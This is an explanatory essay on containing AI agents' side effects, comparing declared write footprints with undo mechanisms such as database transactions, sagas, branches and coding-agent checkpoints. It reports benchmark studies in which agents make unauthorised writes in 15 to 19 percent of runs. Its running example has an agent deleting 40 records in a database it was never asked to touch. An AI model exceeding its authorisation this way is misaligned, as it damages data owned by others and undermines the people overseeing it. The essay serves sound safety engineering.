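# Undoing an AI agent's effects instead of limiting them in advance: transactions, sagas and compensating actions

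## Two ways to limit what an agent changes

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools that change things such as a mailbox, a file system, a booking site or a bank account. As Mraz, Şerban and colleagues describe in *Tracking State Footprints* (2027), the model proposes a tool call by writing text. A surrounding program, the harness, finds the proposal, checks permissions, executes the call and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next call. A run is the whole process from the user's instruction to the model's final answer.

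An effect is any change that a run makes to state outside the model's own computation, such as changing a file or lowering a bank balance. What other people learn from the run is also an effect. When a guest reads an emailed invitation, the guest's new knowledge is a separate effect from the copy on the mail server. The model's own working notes are not effects. *Revisable by Design* (2026) similarly separates an agent's context from the state of the world, because the context can always be cut back to an earlier point, while the world can be restored only partly, depending on the action.

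The people responsible for an agent can limit its effects beforehand, by declaring what it may change and setting up the harness to block other changes, or they can let it act and undo what went wrong. "Undo" here means any way of removing an effect after it has happened, from rollback (restoring recorded earlier values) to a compensating action (a new action that counteracts the old one, such as a refund). Both approaches are much older than language models, since declared limits come from program verification and undo comes mostly from databases.

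To compare them, suppose a company asks an agent to organise a conference. The agent reserves a room for 500, with a cancellation fee of 50, and transfers a deposit of 1,200. It emails 80 guests and edits an attendee file that several colleagues share. Along the way it finds what look like duplicates in a customer database that an outside firm runs, and it deletes 40 of them. The firm keeps deleted records in a bin for 30 days.

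### What a task description leaves out

The instruction "Organise the conference" describes a result. Most people would agree that the agent should book a room and write to the guests, and that it should leave the customer database alone. But the instruction doesn't mention the database, payroll or colleagues' calendars, and nobody could list everything that ought to stay as it is. In artificial intelligence, this difficulty has long been called the frame problem, which is the problem of describing what an action changes without listing everything it doesn't.

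*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often agents make changes that the user did not authorise. Its benchmark, SABENCH, has 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task specifies the desired end state, as in an ordinary benchmark, and also lists the writes that the user has authorised. A deterministic checker counts any other write as collateral damage, apart from a small allowance for bookkeeping. For example, if a user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent also comments on the internal ticket for that outage, the comment is collateral damage even if it looks helpful. Unauthorised writes occurred in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs completed by eleven models, and in 12.8% of the runs that reached the user's goal.

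Those rates don't estimate how often agents overstep in daily use, because every task contains a trap. Also, 45 of the tasks are deliberately ambiguous, such as a request to forward an email when two emails fit the description. In those tasks, any write before a clarifying question counts as damage, while the goal counts as met whatever the agent does. Without them, the share of successful runs with damage falls to 4.1%, so agents still sometimes cause damage when the instruction is clear.

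Newer models from some of the same families still have this problem. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), which tested models including GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, found that agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Most of the agents that overstepped also completed the task, and only 1.5% of all runs involved both overstepping and failure. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped about as often when the extra action directly harmed safety or privacy as when it did not.

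### Modifies clauses and the frame rule

Programmers face the same gap when they write specifications. The tutorial for OpenJML, a tool that checks Java code against formal specifications, gives an example with two counters. The method `increment1` adds one to `counter1`, and its specification covers only that change. Other code sets both counters to zero, calls `increment1`, and asserts that `counter1` is 1 and `counter2` is still 0. OpenJML can verify the first assertion but not the second, even though both are true, because nothing in the specification of `increment1` rules out a change to `counter2`.

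To specify that `increment1` changes nothing else, one would need a line saying that `counter2` keeps its old value, and a similar line for every other variable in the program, including some that are invisible from inside `increment1`. A modifies clause (usually written `assignable` in OpenJML) avoids this by listing the locations that the method may write to. All other locations stay as they were. The method may not write to an unlisted location even if it writes the value that is already there, so a checker can find violations without working out any values. If the programmer supplies no list, the tool treats the method as able to change everything, and one can prove very little after a call to it.

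Such a list is a footprint, the set of things that a program or agent may change (its write footprint) or read (its read footprint). A footprint is "declared" if somebody states it before the run and "recorded" if the harness collects it during the run. Dafny, another verification language, has specifications for both kinds of footprint. SABENCH's list of authorised writes is also a declared write footprint, though the benchmark uses it for marking and doesn't block any writes.

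The word "footprint" comes from separation logic, a method for proving things about programs that change data in place. Its central rule gives an exact account of what a footprint is good for. Specifications have the form {P} C {Q}. If condition P holds beforehand, then command C runs without a memory fault, and if C finishes, condition Q holds afterwards. The symbol ∗ means "and separately": P ∗ R is true of a memory that splits into two parts with no cell in common, one of which satisfies P and the other R. The frame rule, which Reynolds (2002), in *Separation Logic*, credits to Peter O'Hearn, allows the following inference:

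```
     {P} C {Q}
-------------------
 {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}
```

This means that if C leads from P to Q, it also does so inside a larger memory, and any separate fact R about the rest of that memory stays true. Someone proving {P} C {Q} therefore has to think only about the cells that C uses, because the rule guarantees that everything else is preserved. O'Hearn's later review article, also titled *Separation Logic*, explains that the rule's name is a homage to the frame problem.

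The rule's one side condition is that C must not modify any variable that occurs free in R. It is needed because ∗ splits only the memory cells, and both parts still share the program's named variables, which one can think of as registers.

The frame rule depends on the separateness that ∗ requires. An older rule had a plain "and" in place of ∗, and Reynolds shows that it can lead to a false conclusion. If the cell at address y contains 3 and a command stores 4 in the cell at address x, the older rule lets one conclude that y's cell still contains 3 afterwards, which is false if x and y are the same address. With ∗, the starting assumption excludes that case. Office software also has many cases of two names for the same data. If another program takes its data from a shared file, editing the file also changes whatever that program produces, so a footprint that lists only the file is wrong.

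Here is a sketch of why the frame rule holds. Suppose the memory is split into a part where P is true and a part where R is true, and C runs on the P part alone. We assume {P} C {Q} is true, so C runs without a memory fault. Using a missing cell would cause a fault, so C uses only the P part and any new cells it creates. When the R part is put back, C does what it did before and leaves the R part unchanged. The argument depends on {P} C {Q} being true for every possible execution of C.

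Nobody has such a proof for a language model, so with an agent the guarantee has to come from the harness, which can refuse any call that would write outside the footprint. Mraz and colleagues likewise require the guarantees to come from a deterministic component, because the plans and actions come from a model and may be wrong.

### The two guarantees

Let F be the declared write footprint. Let D be the recoverable domain, the part of the world whose old contents an undo can bring back. A location is anything that has a value, such as a memory cell, a database row, a bank balance or what a particular guest knows. The value of location ℓ at time t is s(ℓ, t), and the run starts at time 0. Leaving aside what other people write in the meantime, the guarantees are these:

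- **Footprint:** in every run, each location outside F keeps its value. For every run and every moment t in it, if ℓ ∉ F then s(ℓ, t) = s(ℓ, 0).
- **Undo:** after an aborted run and its recovery, each location in D has its old value again. For every aborted run whose recovery ends at time e, if ℓ ∈ D then s(ℓ, e) = s(ℓ, 0).

To abort a run is to discard its effects. To commit it is to make them final.

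If the customer database lies outside F, the 40 deletions never happen, in this run or any other. If the company relies on undo instead, they happen and last until somebody aborts the run, which is unlikely once a room is reserved and guests are replying. The undo guarantee covers only aborted runs, and a check of the end result would let through runs like those in *Task Success Is Not Enough* that succeeded but caused collateral damage.

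Suppose somebody aborts the run a day later and all 40 records are restored from the bin. The undo guarantee has held, but a salesperson who looked up one of those customers during that day found nothing. Undo guarantees only the state after recovery, whereas a footprint holds at every moment of the run. OpenJML applies this so strictly that it forbids writing to a location outside the footprint even when the value stays the same.

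F is where the agent may write and D is where recovery reaches, but they need not be complements. The attendee file can belong to both. The guests' knowledge of the conference belongs to F, since the agent was meant to invite them, but no technique can put it in D. *Cordon* (2026), a transaction system for agents, draws a similar boundary. Local writes and deletions can be undone within their transaction, but a message or network request may become irreversible once released.

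Another weakness of a footprint is that it limits where an agent writes but not what it writes there. If the agent fills the attendee file with nonsense, it has stayed inside F, but an undo can still repair the file.

### The argument for undo, and its five premises

The main reason to prefer undo is that footprints are hard to write in advance. Mraz and colleagues illustrate this with the removal of an outdated argument from the web framework Django. A planner divides the job among several agents and gives each its own part of the code, so no two should write to the same place. Two of them then edit the same test file, and one of those two also relies on an attribute that an earlier agent has just deleted. The plan included neither dependency, because an agent's reads and writes emerge only as it works.

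A list of permitted changes that is too narrow blocks useful work, but widening it to avoid this brings it closer to permitting everything, which would guarantee nothing. Even for small, artificial office tasks, *Task Success Is Not Enough* had to decide which object and fields the agent could edit and whether it could notify anyone. It presents these choices as a default that others can audit and doesn't claim that they are right for everybody.

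With undo, the company can postpone all of these decisions. *POLAR* (2026) reports that planning theory calls an action reversible if some sequence of actions afterwards restores the initial state. If every action in a run is reversible in this sense, the company can let the agent work, keep a record, and then compare that record with the footprint F it would have declared had it known what the task involved. It commits the run if the agent stayed within F and undoes it otherwise. Either way, no location outside F ends up with a different value because of the agent. The company gets the same final-state protection as it would from a declared footprint, without having to write F in advance. It can also undo a run that stayed inside F but did poor work. If this is right, a declared footprint is an inferior substitute for a good undo.

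I think the argument goes through, but only with five premises:

1. The record contains every effect.
2. Each effect has an inverse that the responsible party can carry out.
3. Somebody notices the mistake while the inverse still works.
4. Nobody has acted on the effect in the meantime.
5. Undoing the effect destroys no one else's later work.

Each premise addresses one difference between the guarantees. A complete record and workable inverses (premises 1 and 2) extend D to everything the agent can change. Timely notice (premise 3) turns bad runs into aborted runs. If nobody has acted on an effect (premise 4), the delay before recovery does no harm. Premise 5 is needed because the undo guarantee, taken literally, restores a location's old value even if others have written to it since.

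Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, reach a similar list by a different method, sorting AI agents' tools into classes by how far their effects can be undone. For exact restoration, they require a full record of the prior state, existing authority to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider who has seen, received or acted on the change. Their conclusion adds the protection of later work. Their description of a tool includes time limits as an optional entry.

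In the conference example, the connection may drop after the agent requests the transfer of 1,200 but before an answer arrives. The record then contains a request but no outcome, so the agent cannot tell whether the money has gone, and it may pay twice if it tries again. The usual protection is an idempotency key, an identifier that the sender attaches to a request so that repeating the request does not repeat its effect. The bank stores the key with the outcome. If the same key arrives again, the bank returns the stored outcome and moves no money.

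Mraz and colleagues propose deriving the keys from the identifier of the task. This suits agents because a model that starts over may produce different output the second time. But the bank has to cooperate. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a caller's own notes cannot make up for a receiving service that keeps no record of past requests. The key also prevents only a second payment and does not remove the first. The undo needs the same protection, because a refund that goes through twice is a new mistake. In its review of earlier systems, *Agent libOS* (2026) mentions the requirement that outside tasks either be idempotent or have an idempotent rollback.

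Whether an action can be undone depends partly on who controls the inverse. The company can cancel the room by itself and lose 50, a small loss that most people would accept, but it gets the deposit back only if the recipient returns it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with persistent memory, explains that payments, messages and deletions often have no literal undo because the agent does not own them. Of the 435 works the survey coded, only 27 offered any rollback mechanism. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* notes that even where a compensating action exists, it is a separate operation that needs its own permissions and can fail independently.

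For the deleted customers, premise 3 depends on whether the company notices the mistake before day 31, when the bin is empty. If some of the 40 records were real customers who order twice a year, the company may well not find out until day 90. Some mistakes also trigger no error. In the Django example, the tests still passed after the two agents had collided in the test file.

Premise 4 fails for the 80 emails as soon as one guest reads the invitation and buys a train ticket. Deleting the message from the server doesn't help that guest. A correction may help, but it is a second message, and the guest has still bought the ticket.

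The company owns the attendee file, so it can save a copy before the agent starts. But if a colleague adds ten names after the agent's edit, restoring the saved copy removes all ten. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on small files, and in all eight cases with a later edit, restoring the saved copy erased that edit. They also had an agent's tool create a database table, added a row on behalf of a later user, and then dropped the table. The database matched its original state, and the later user's row was gone. These constructed tests show that such losses can happen, but they don't measure how often. A recovery procedure that compared only the state before the run with the state after recovery would have reported success.

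## Database transactions and rollback

In Waghmare and Sufi's test, a later user lost a row because other people could write to the agent's new table before anyone had decided whether to keep it. A database transaction prevents this. It groups operations so that either all of them take effect or none do. In a database such as PostgreSQL, other users can't see a table created in a transaction until the transaction commits.

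*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) traces the idea of a transaction to contract law, where the parties negotiate and then a signature binds either all of them or none. Database designers usually want transactions to have four properties, abbreviated as ACID. Atomicity means that either all of a transaction's changes take effect or none do. Consistency means that a transaction that starts from a state satisfying the database's rules also ends in one. Isolation keeps transactions that run at the same time from seeing each other's unfinished work, and durability ensures that the effects of a committed transaction survive a crash. Gray's list leaves out isolation, though he explains why a database needs it.

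A database's consistency rules prevent few of an agent's mistakes. A typical rule is that every order must belong to an existing customer. Deleting 40 customers who have no orders satisfies that rule, even if the deletion was a mistake.

### How a rollback works

Suppose the company plans its conference in its own database, and the agent makes three writes in one transaction. It deducts the deposit of 1,200 from a budget of 5,000, records Hall A as the room, and deducts another 50 in case of cancellation. Then it finds that Hall A seats only 300 and aborts the transaction.

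For each write, the database has added a record to a log, with the old value and the new one. (Gray's format also has the transaction's name and pointers to its previous and next records, since many transactions share one log.) To abort, the database walks through the transaction's records from last to first and puts each old value back:

| Log record | Item | Old value | New value | Order of undo | Budget and room after this undo |
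|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | budget | 5,000 | 3,800 | third | 5,000, no room |
| 2 | room | none | Hall A | second | 3,800, no room |
| 3 | budget | 3,800 | 3,750 | first | 3,800, Hall A |

The order matters because the agent changed the budget twice. Undoing the changes in the order they were made would set the budget to 5,000, clear the room and then set the budget to 3,800, leaving it 1,200 below its original value.

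This works for any number of writes. If write i, for i from 1 to n, replaced the old value oᵢ at location ℓᵢ, the abort sets ℓₙ to oₙ, then ℓₙ₋₁ to oₙ₋₁, and so on down to ℓ₁. For any location ℓ that the transaction changed, the last of these assignments to ℓ restores the value that the transaction's first write there replaced, which is the value from before the transaction. So s(ℓ, e) = s(ℓ, 0), as the undo guarantee requires, provided that nobody else wrote to ℓ in the meantime.

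The log record has to reach permanent storage before the changed value does, a rule known as write-ahead logging. If the budget of 3,800 reached the disk first and the power then failed, nothing would show that the budget used to be 5,000. The database commits a transaction by writing a commit record to the log. After a crash, it undoes every transaction that has no commit record and, where necessary, reapplies the new values of those that have one. It may crash again while doing this, so Gray requires that an undo be safe to repeat. Setting the budget to 5,000 twice is harmless, but adding 1,200 back twice would leave it at 6,200, so the database uses version numbers to tell whether it has already applied a record.

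The budget is 3,800 while the agent's transaction is running, but it could change if the transaction is rolled back. A colleague's transaction might read that figure, refuse a purchase because of it, and commit. As Gray points out, undoing the agent's transaction would then require undoing the colleague's, which is already final.

Databases avoid this by hiding uncommitted values. They can use locking, where the agent's transaction takes an exclusive lock on the budget before changing it and holds the lock until it commits or aborts, while anyone else who needs the budget waits. They can also keep several versions, so that other users see the old 5,000 until the agent's transaction commits. The values a transaction reads must also stay constant, or it could read the same record twice and get different results.

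### Five premises without a declaration

The database meets all the conditions for undo. Every write passes through the database software, which logs it (premise 1) and can restore the old value on its own (premise 2). Nobody else has seen the new value, so nobody else can have acted on it (premise 4), and the exclusive lock ensures that undoing the write destroys no later work (premise 5).

The undo window, the period during which the undo still works, stays open until the commit, so any mistake caught before then can be undone (premise 3). The database's rules and the program's own checks still have to catch it. Gray estimates that at least one in a hundred transactions fails because of data-entry or authorisation errors. He notes that a program that finds bad input can abort without extra work, because the machinery for undoing is already there. Once the transaction has committed, only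 a further transaction can correct a mistake, such as paying the difference to someone who was underpaid.

Isolation also removes one advantage footprints had over rollback, that they hold throughout a run. If the agent had deleted the salesperson's customer in an uncommitted transaction, the salesperson would have seen the old record or waited for the lock. Nobody outside an aborted transaction ever sees its changes.

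The database does all this without a declared footprint. In Gray's description, every transaction has a set of inputs, which other transactions may read, and a set of outputs, which others may neither read nor write. Some early systems tried to predict both sets in advance and delayed any transaction that might conflict with one already running. IBM's IMS seems to have been the first to do so, and it dropped this approach in 1973. Locking each object when a transaction first uses it proved simpler and more efficient. The footprint then emerges as the transaction runs, as it did with Mraz and colleagues' coding agents.

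This history is probably the best evidence in favor of undo, since database designers tried declaring footprints and found that they could do without. But IMS used the declarations to schedule programs, not to stop them from changing things they shouldn't. Databases still use declarations to prevent such changes, in the form of access permissions. An administrator who wants to be sure that an agent never deletes customers withholds the permission to delete instead of relying on rollback.

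Databases isolate transactions by locking data, which makes other transactions wait. Gray's transactions lasted a second or two. An agent organising a conference may need an hour, most of it spent waiting for the model or for people's replies, and its locks would keep colleagues from using the budget throughout. Two transactions can also deadlock, each waiting for a lock that the other holds, and the database must then abort one. Gray reports that deadlocks per second appear to rise with the square of the number of concurrent transactions and the fourth power of their size. By that rule, making transactions ten times as large would multiply deadlocks by 10,000.

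He proposes letting a transaction release its locks while it isn't changing anything. Other transactions can then read and overwrite its uncommitted values, so restoring old values no longer works. If the agent takes 1,200 from the budget of 5,000, a colleague takes 300, and the agent aborts, restoring the old value gives 5,000 and loses the colleague's 300. The log should instead record the difference, so that undoing the agent's change adds 1,200 back and gives the correct 4,700.

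Undoing a change by subtracting the difference works because additions and subtractions give the same result in any order. Gray admits that "no one knows how far this trick can be generalized", and it fails for some changes. If the agent rewrites a paragraph and a colleague then edits the new version, there is no difference to subtract. Premise 4 also no longer holds, because a colleague may already have refused a purchase when the balance looked low.

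An agent could instead do its reading and thinking outside any transaction and open a short one at the end for its writes. He and Yu (2026) point out in *When AI Agents Commit* that the database then isolates only the writes, while the data, evidence and policies behind them may have changed as the agent reasoned. The stricter version of their solution commits a transaction only if every value the model used is unchanged. The weaker version rechecks the proposed effect under current data and policy. Their prototype blocked all the anomalies they injected and added 3.22 milliseconds to the average commit, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to reason. However, an agent whose inputs have changed may have to reason again.

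### Real actions and other people's systems

Gray divides a program's actions into unprotected, protected and real ones. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, do not need to be undone. The system can and must undo protected actions, such as changes to database records. Real actions, such as operating a cash dispenser or moving the wings of an aeroplane, cannot be undone. Gray also counts committing a transaction as a real action.

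Gray illustrates the limit of logging with the story of Theseus, who unrolled a ball of string in the Labyrinth, killed the Minotaur and followed the string back out. The string was a log that let him retrace his path, but he could not use it to undo the killing.

The 80 invitations in the conference example are real actions, and so is the transfer of 1,200 from the point of view of the company's own database. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) makes the same distinction for several agents that share a data store. Aborting a commit leaves the store unchanged but can't retract the agents' earlier emails, payments or calls to outside services. Even in a successful run, emails may go out in a different order from the changes they report.

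Gray's rule is to defer real actions until the transaction commits. That works for an invitation, but the agent can't finish its plan until the hotel has confirmed the room. Ideally, one transaction would cover the company, the hotel and the bank, so that either the room is booked and the deposit paid or neither happens. Databases on different machines can do this with a protocol called two-phase commit:

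1. A coordinator asks every participant to prepare. Each one makes sure that it can still either commit or abort, even after a crash, and then votes yes. A participant that can't promise this votes no.
2. If all the votes are yes, the coordinator records the decision to commit and tells everyone. Otherwise it tells everyone to abort.

Gray compares two-phase commit to a wedding, in which the minister asks each partner "Do you?" before pronouncing them married. A participant may abort for any reason until it votes yes, after which it must wait for the coordinator's decision.

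The promise is necessary because the participants can't all commit at the same instant. If the hotel committed immediately and the bank then refused the transfer, the hotel could no longer roll back. And if the hotel could back out after voting yes, the bank might already have sent the money.

An ordinary booking service has no separate prepare step. It receives a request, books the room and sends a confirmation, so the hotel has already committed when the confirmation arrives. Some hotels will hold a room for 24 hours, which is close to a prepare step, but they then release it on their own authority. Two-phase commit would require the hotel to hold the room until the coordinator decided, however long that took. A hotel has good reason to refuse, since a crash at the customer's end could block a room that someone else would pay for.

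Gray discusses nearly the same case, with a travel agent who books flights, cars and hotels, and concludes that the transaction concept "crumbles under this example". Each booking is a complete transaction with another firm, so the travel agent can reverse it only through a compensating action such as a cancellation.

### Agentic transactions

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) applies the vocabulary of databases to language-model agents. It defines an agentic transaction as a bounded sequence of steps τ = ⟨r₁, …, rₙ⟩ that an agent takes to accomplish a task. Each step rᵢ = (cᵢ, aᵢ, fᵢ) consists of the context cᵢ that the model receives, the action aᵢ that calls a tool or a stored skill, and the feedback fᵢ from the environment. The transaction commits only if it meets the task's conditions and preserves certain invariants. Otherwise, the system must roll back its effects or compensate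 for them.

The four guarantees keep their names but become looser. Atomicity requires the system to roll back or compensate for all "recoverable" effects, whereas in Gray's definition no effect of an aborted transaction survives. Consistency allows two runs to take different routes, as long as the committed result fits the task and the evidence. Isolation extends to prompts and memories, because one agent's failed attempt can mislead another through them. Durability requires the system to preserve the committed results and their supporting evidence after the model's context is gone.

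The prototype, ACID-Agent, analyses data files in cycles of exploring the data, running code and checking the result. If the check fails, the system leaves the attempt out of both the workspace and the agent's memory, and retries up to twice. A database can test its rules exactly, but this check is partly an estimate. The system looks for execution errors, asks a language model for criticism, and measures a small model's confidence in the code with and without the evidence from the data. If the evidence makes little difference, the code probably isn't based on it, and the system retries.

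Sun and colleagues tested the prototype on KramaBench, a set of 104 data-science tasks. It scored 74.6% with Qwen3.5 and 77.4% with GLM-5.2, compared with 64.0% and 74.2% for the same models in Anthropic's Claude Code harness. It also took more than twice as many coding steps, and the cost with GLM-5.2 rose from $0.12 to $0.61. Discarding failed work seems to help, because the score on the benchmark's environmental tasks fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when the researchers let failed attempts write to the workspace and memory.

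But these scores measure correct answers. ACID-Agent rolls back only workspace files and the agent's own memory, and no experiment tested whether it could undo an email or a payment.

*VST* (2026), which describes a system of agents that search for investment signals, uses the terms "atomic commit" and "exact rollback" for still weaker guarantees. It explicitly disclaims both atomicity in a crash and durability, and the system's rollback is a best-effort restoration of the application's own stores, such as its pool of signals and its memory of past reports. Anyone who relies on an agent system's "rollback" therefore needs to know which stores it covers.

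### Private copies of a database

Many newer databases can give an agent a branch, a private copy that it can change without affecting the original. The branch takes little time or storage to create because it shares with the original all the data that hasn't changed in either. When the agent has finished, someone merges the branch into the main database or drops it.

*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that adds loyalty tiers to a customer database. It creates a branch and adds a column for the tier, then creates a second branch from the first and fills in the column. Tests show that nearly all customers have landed in the lowest tier. The agent goes back to the first branch, creates a third with better thresholds, and merges that one when the tests pass.

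A single transaction can return to an earlier savepoint, but only by discarding every change made after it, so the agent can't keep two alternatives and compare them. A transaction that stays open for hours also forces the database to keep old row versions that it would otherwise delete.

Agents already use branches heavily. Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues report in *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) that at Neon, a hosted version of PostgreSQL, agents created 20 times as many branches as humans and performed 50 times as many rollbacks. The databases tested in BranchBench, a benchmark published in April 2026, weren't ready for much heavier use. None of the six completed all five workloads within two hours. In a search that needed 1,000 steps, Neon completed 33 because it allowed only 20 live branches at once. Dolt, a database modelled on the version-control system Git, completed 170 because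 its reads slowed down as branches and changes accumulated.

Dropping a branch satisfies premise 5 without locks. Colleagues who worked in the main database while the agent used its branch lose nothing, because the agent's changes were never there. Merging a branch is harder, because if the agent and a colleague have both changed the same row, something has to decide between the two versions. BranchBench avoids this problem by assuming a single task and no other users, and Neon had no merge operation.

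*GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports about ten merge conflicts per 100,000 attempts at the company Bauplan, whose lakehouse stores analytical tables as files in the cloud. The rate is low because code generates the tables, and a conflict arises only when two people or agents change the same code at the same time. A shared list of attendees, which people edit by hand, would have many more conflicts.

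GitLake gives every run of a data pipeline its own temporary branch, which is merged into the main branch only if the run succeeds. If a pipeline updates three tables in turn, each calculated from the one before, and fails after the first, readers of the main branch still see three consistent old tables instead of one new table and two old ones. If the run succeeds, all three tables change at once. If a merge turns out to be a mistake, or an agent drops a table, a company can return to an earlier snapshot.

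Sheng and colleagues found a flaw in their design using Alloy, a tool that searches a simplified model of a system for counterexamples. After a failed run, GitLake keeps the temporary branch so that engineers can look for the cause. Another agent can start its own branch from that half-finished state and later merge it into the main branch, which then contains the mixture of old and new tables that the design was meant to prevent. The second agent has acted on an effect that the system had discarded (premise 4). A conventional database avoids this by hiding an aborted transaction's values from everyone else. Forbidding branches that start from other branches would fix the flaw, but agents use them to resume failed work, so the researchers leave the question open.

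All of these branches protect tables in one storage system. *Zeta-Lite* (2026) describes a small database that runs inside a web browser and lets an agent merge or drop changes to both the structure and the contents of its tables, but only within that database. An agent's work usually extends beyond the database. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that loads data into a Python program, then tries out different table structures. Branching only the database leaves Python with outdated information about the tables, while branching only Python lets the experimental changes leak from one branch into another. A correct branch has to include both at the same moment, even though they share no transaction.

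Ang and colleagues see two options for web services. The service can offer versions of its own state, or the agent can practise on an approximation, such as recorded responses or a simulation. In the conference example, the agent could record Hall A in a branch of the company's database and drop the branch an hour later. If it had also booked the hall with the hotel, dropping the branch would not cancel the booking, and the hotel would still expect 500 people.

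## Checkpoints restore the agent, not the world

Many coding agents offer a simpler kind of undo than a database branch. They work directly on the user's files and save checkpoints, which are copies of state that the system can later return to. Unlike a database, which logs every write, a checkpoint can restore only what its designers chose to copy.

An agent's work depends on its conversation, on the files and running programs of the machine it uses, and on state that other people hold. The conversation consists of the user's instructions, the model's replies and the results of tool calls. The harness stores it as text, so a checkpoint can save all of it. Files are easy to copy, and a snapshot of a whole virtual machine also captures running programs. A checkpoint can't restore a bank's ledger, a hotel's reservations or guests' inboxes, because only their owners can do that.

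Suppose a checkpoint from time c covers a set of locations K, and we restore it at time r. Each location ℓ in K returns to its old value s(ℓ, c), while every location outside K keeps its current value s(ℓ, r), so the result mixes values from two times. If the checkpoint in the conference example dates from just before the deposit, the restored conversation has no record of the transfer, but 1,200 has left the account. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model and gives the example of a coding agent that removes malware from a project and then scans it. A later restore brings back the infected files but keeps the passing scan result.

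### What coding agents save

Coding agents differ in how they treat shell commands, the instructions they type into a terminal to run tests, move files or install software. Anthropic's Claude Code saves a checkpoint before every user prompt, but it tracks only the edits it makes with its own file-editing tools. If it changes a file with a shell command, rewinding to a checkpoint doesn't reverse the change. The checkpoints also miss most edits by subagents, the helpers that the main agent starts for parts of a job.

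Cline, another coding agent, copies the project's files after each tool use, including shell commands. This satisfies premise 1 (a complete record) for the project folder, since the copy contains every change there, however the agent made it. Google's Gemini CLI also copies the whole folder, along with the conversation, before a file-changing tool runs. But this feature is off by default, according to Gemini CLI's *Checkpointing*.

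None of this undoes changes beyond the user's machine. Visual Studio Code's *Review and revert agent changes* says that the editor's checkpoints restore the affected files and the chat history, but don't reverse completed terminal commands, network requests, deployments or changes in external services. To reverse changes in an external service, users need whatever recovery controls that service offers.

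Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, the manual for a website where people build apps with an agent, describes the broadest checkpoints of this group. They include installed packages, the agent's memory and the contents of the project's database. By default, a rollback does not change the database. Users can choose to restore the development database, used for building and testing, but restoring the production database, used by real customers, requires a separate procedure. This caution makes sense because customers keep writing to the production database, and an automatic restore would erase what they entered after the checkpoint. But it also means that the restored code may run against tables that the agent restructured after the checkpoint.

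| Agent | When it saves | Conversation | Files | Databases and other services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | before each user prompt | yes | edits by its own file tools | no |
| Visual Studio Code | before each request | yes | affected files in the workspace | no |
| Gemini CLI | before a file-changing tool runs, if switched on | yes, with the pending tool call | whole project folder | no |
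| Replit | at milestones in the work | yes | whole project, with packages | development database on request |

Cline's makers suggest that users let the agent move fast instead of carefully reviewing every change, because with checkpoints "the cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero". This is roughly true for code in a folder that nobody else uses, but not for an email, because restoring a checkpoint doesn't unsend it.

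Restoring the conversation needs more care than restoring files. Claude Code lets the user restore either one or both. If the user restores only the files, the conversation still describes edits that no longer exist, and the model may rely on them. If the user restores the conversation, the agent loses its account of what it did. This is harmless for file edits as long as the files are restored too, but that account may have been the agent's only record of a payment. In that case, the restore breaks premise 1 while the payment stands.

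### Why a restored agent may pay twice

Engineers have long known that an ordinary program restored from a checkpoint may repeat an outside effect. The usual defence is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same when a request is repeated. A payroll program that restarts from before a payment runs the same code on the same data. If the key is a random number, the surrounding software can record it the first time and supply it again, so the bank recognises the repeat.

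A language model may produce different text when given the same input twice. It generates text in small pieces called tokens, usually with some randomness. Even with the randomness turned off, tiny rounding differences in the processor's arithmetic can change one token, and all later tokens depend on it. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that the existing protections assume a caller will send an identical request the second time. In their example, an agent transfers $500 under a reference number it made up, then crashes because of a fault in another service. The harness restores the agent to a point before the transfer. The agent pays again under a new number, and the bank's records show two ordinary payments.

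Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code running the open model Qwen3-32B. They simulated the outside services, including a bank that checked for repeated reference numbers, and placed the checkpoint just before the irreversible action. The action took effect twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten trials without one.

The second figure is unsurprising, since an agent that never goes back has little reason to act twice. The more important result is that the duplicate check failed every time. Still, ten failures in ten trials are statistically compatible with a true failure rate of about 70%, and the test covered only one model. The agent also invented its own reference number. The bank might have caught the repeats if the harness had derived a key from the task, as Mraz and colleagues propose, but the experiment didn't test this.

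A fixed key can also block a payment the user wants. People often return to a checkpoint because they want the agent to do something different. If the agent then pays a different hotel under the old key, a bank that checks only the key will return the earlier result and send no money.

Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back a one-time approval that the agent has already used, together with a conversation in which the approval is still unused. In the experiments, an approval service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again in both trials. A service that kept its own list of used approvals refused it every time, because the list was outside the restored state.

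Zheng and colleagues' remedy, also called ACRFence, applies the same idea to all irreversible tool calls. A program between the agent and its tools logs each such call. After a restore, a second language model compares every new call with the log, ignoring details that normally vary, such as reference numbers and timestamps, and checking those that show what the agent intends, such as the amount and the recipient. If the new call means the same as a logged one, the program returns the old response without running the call again. If the meaning differs, the program blocks the call, shows the earlier one and requires an explicit decision to start a new branch of the work. It also warns the agent before the agent reuses a spent approval.

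Zheng and colleagues have not yet built ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the second model could classify a call incorrectly. If the company owed the same hotel a second deposit of 1,200, for instance, the comparison might wrongly treat that payment as a repeat and never send it.

Gemini CLI avoids part of the problem by saving the pending tool call with the checkpoint. After a restore, it proposes the same call again, and the user can run it, change it or ignore it. But this covers only that one call, and the model generates all later calls anew.

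Repeated effects are a common complaint among people who build agents. Zheng and colleagues looked at 12 agent frameworks and coding assistants and found none that guarantees a tool call takes effect exactly once. CrewAI users reported repeated emails, n8n users reported repeated charges, and tools in LangGraph ran again when an agent resumed. Some of these complaints concern ordinary retries rather than restores, and complaints alone don't establish how often the problem occurs.

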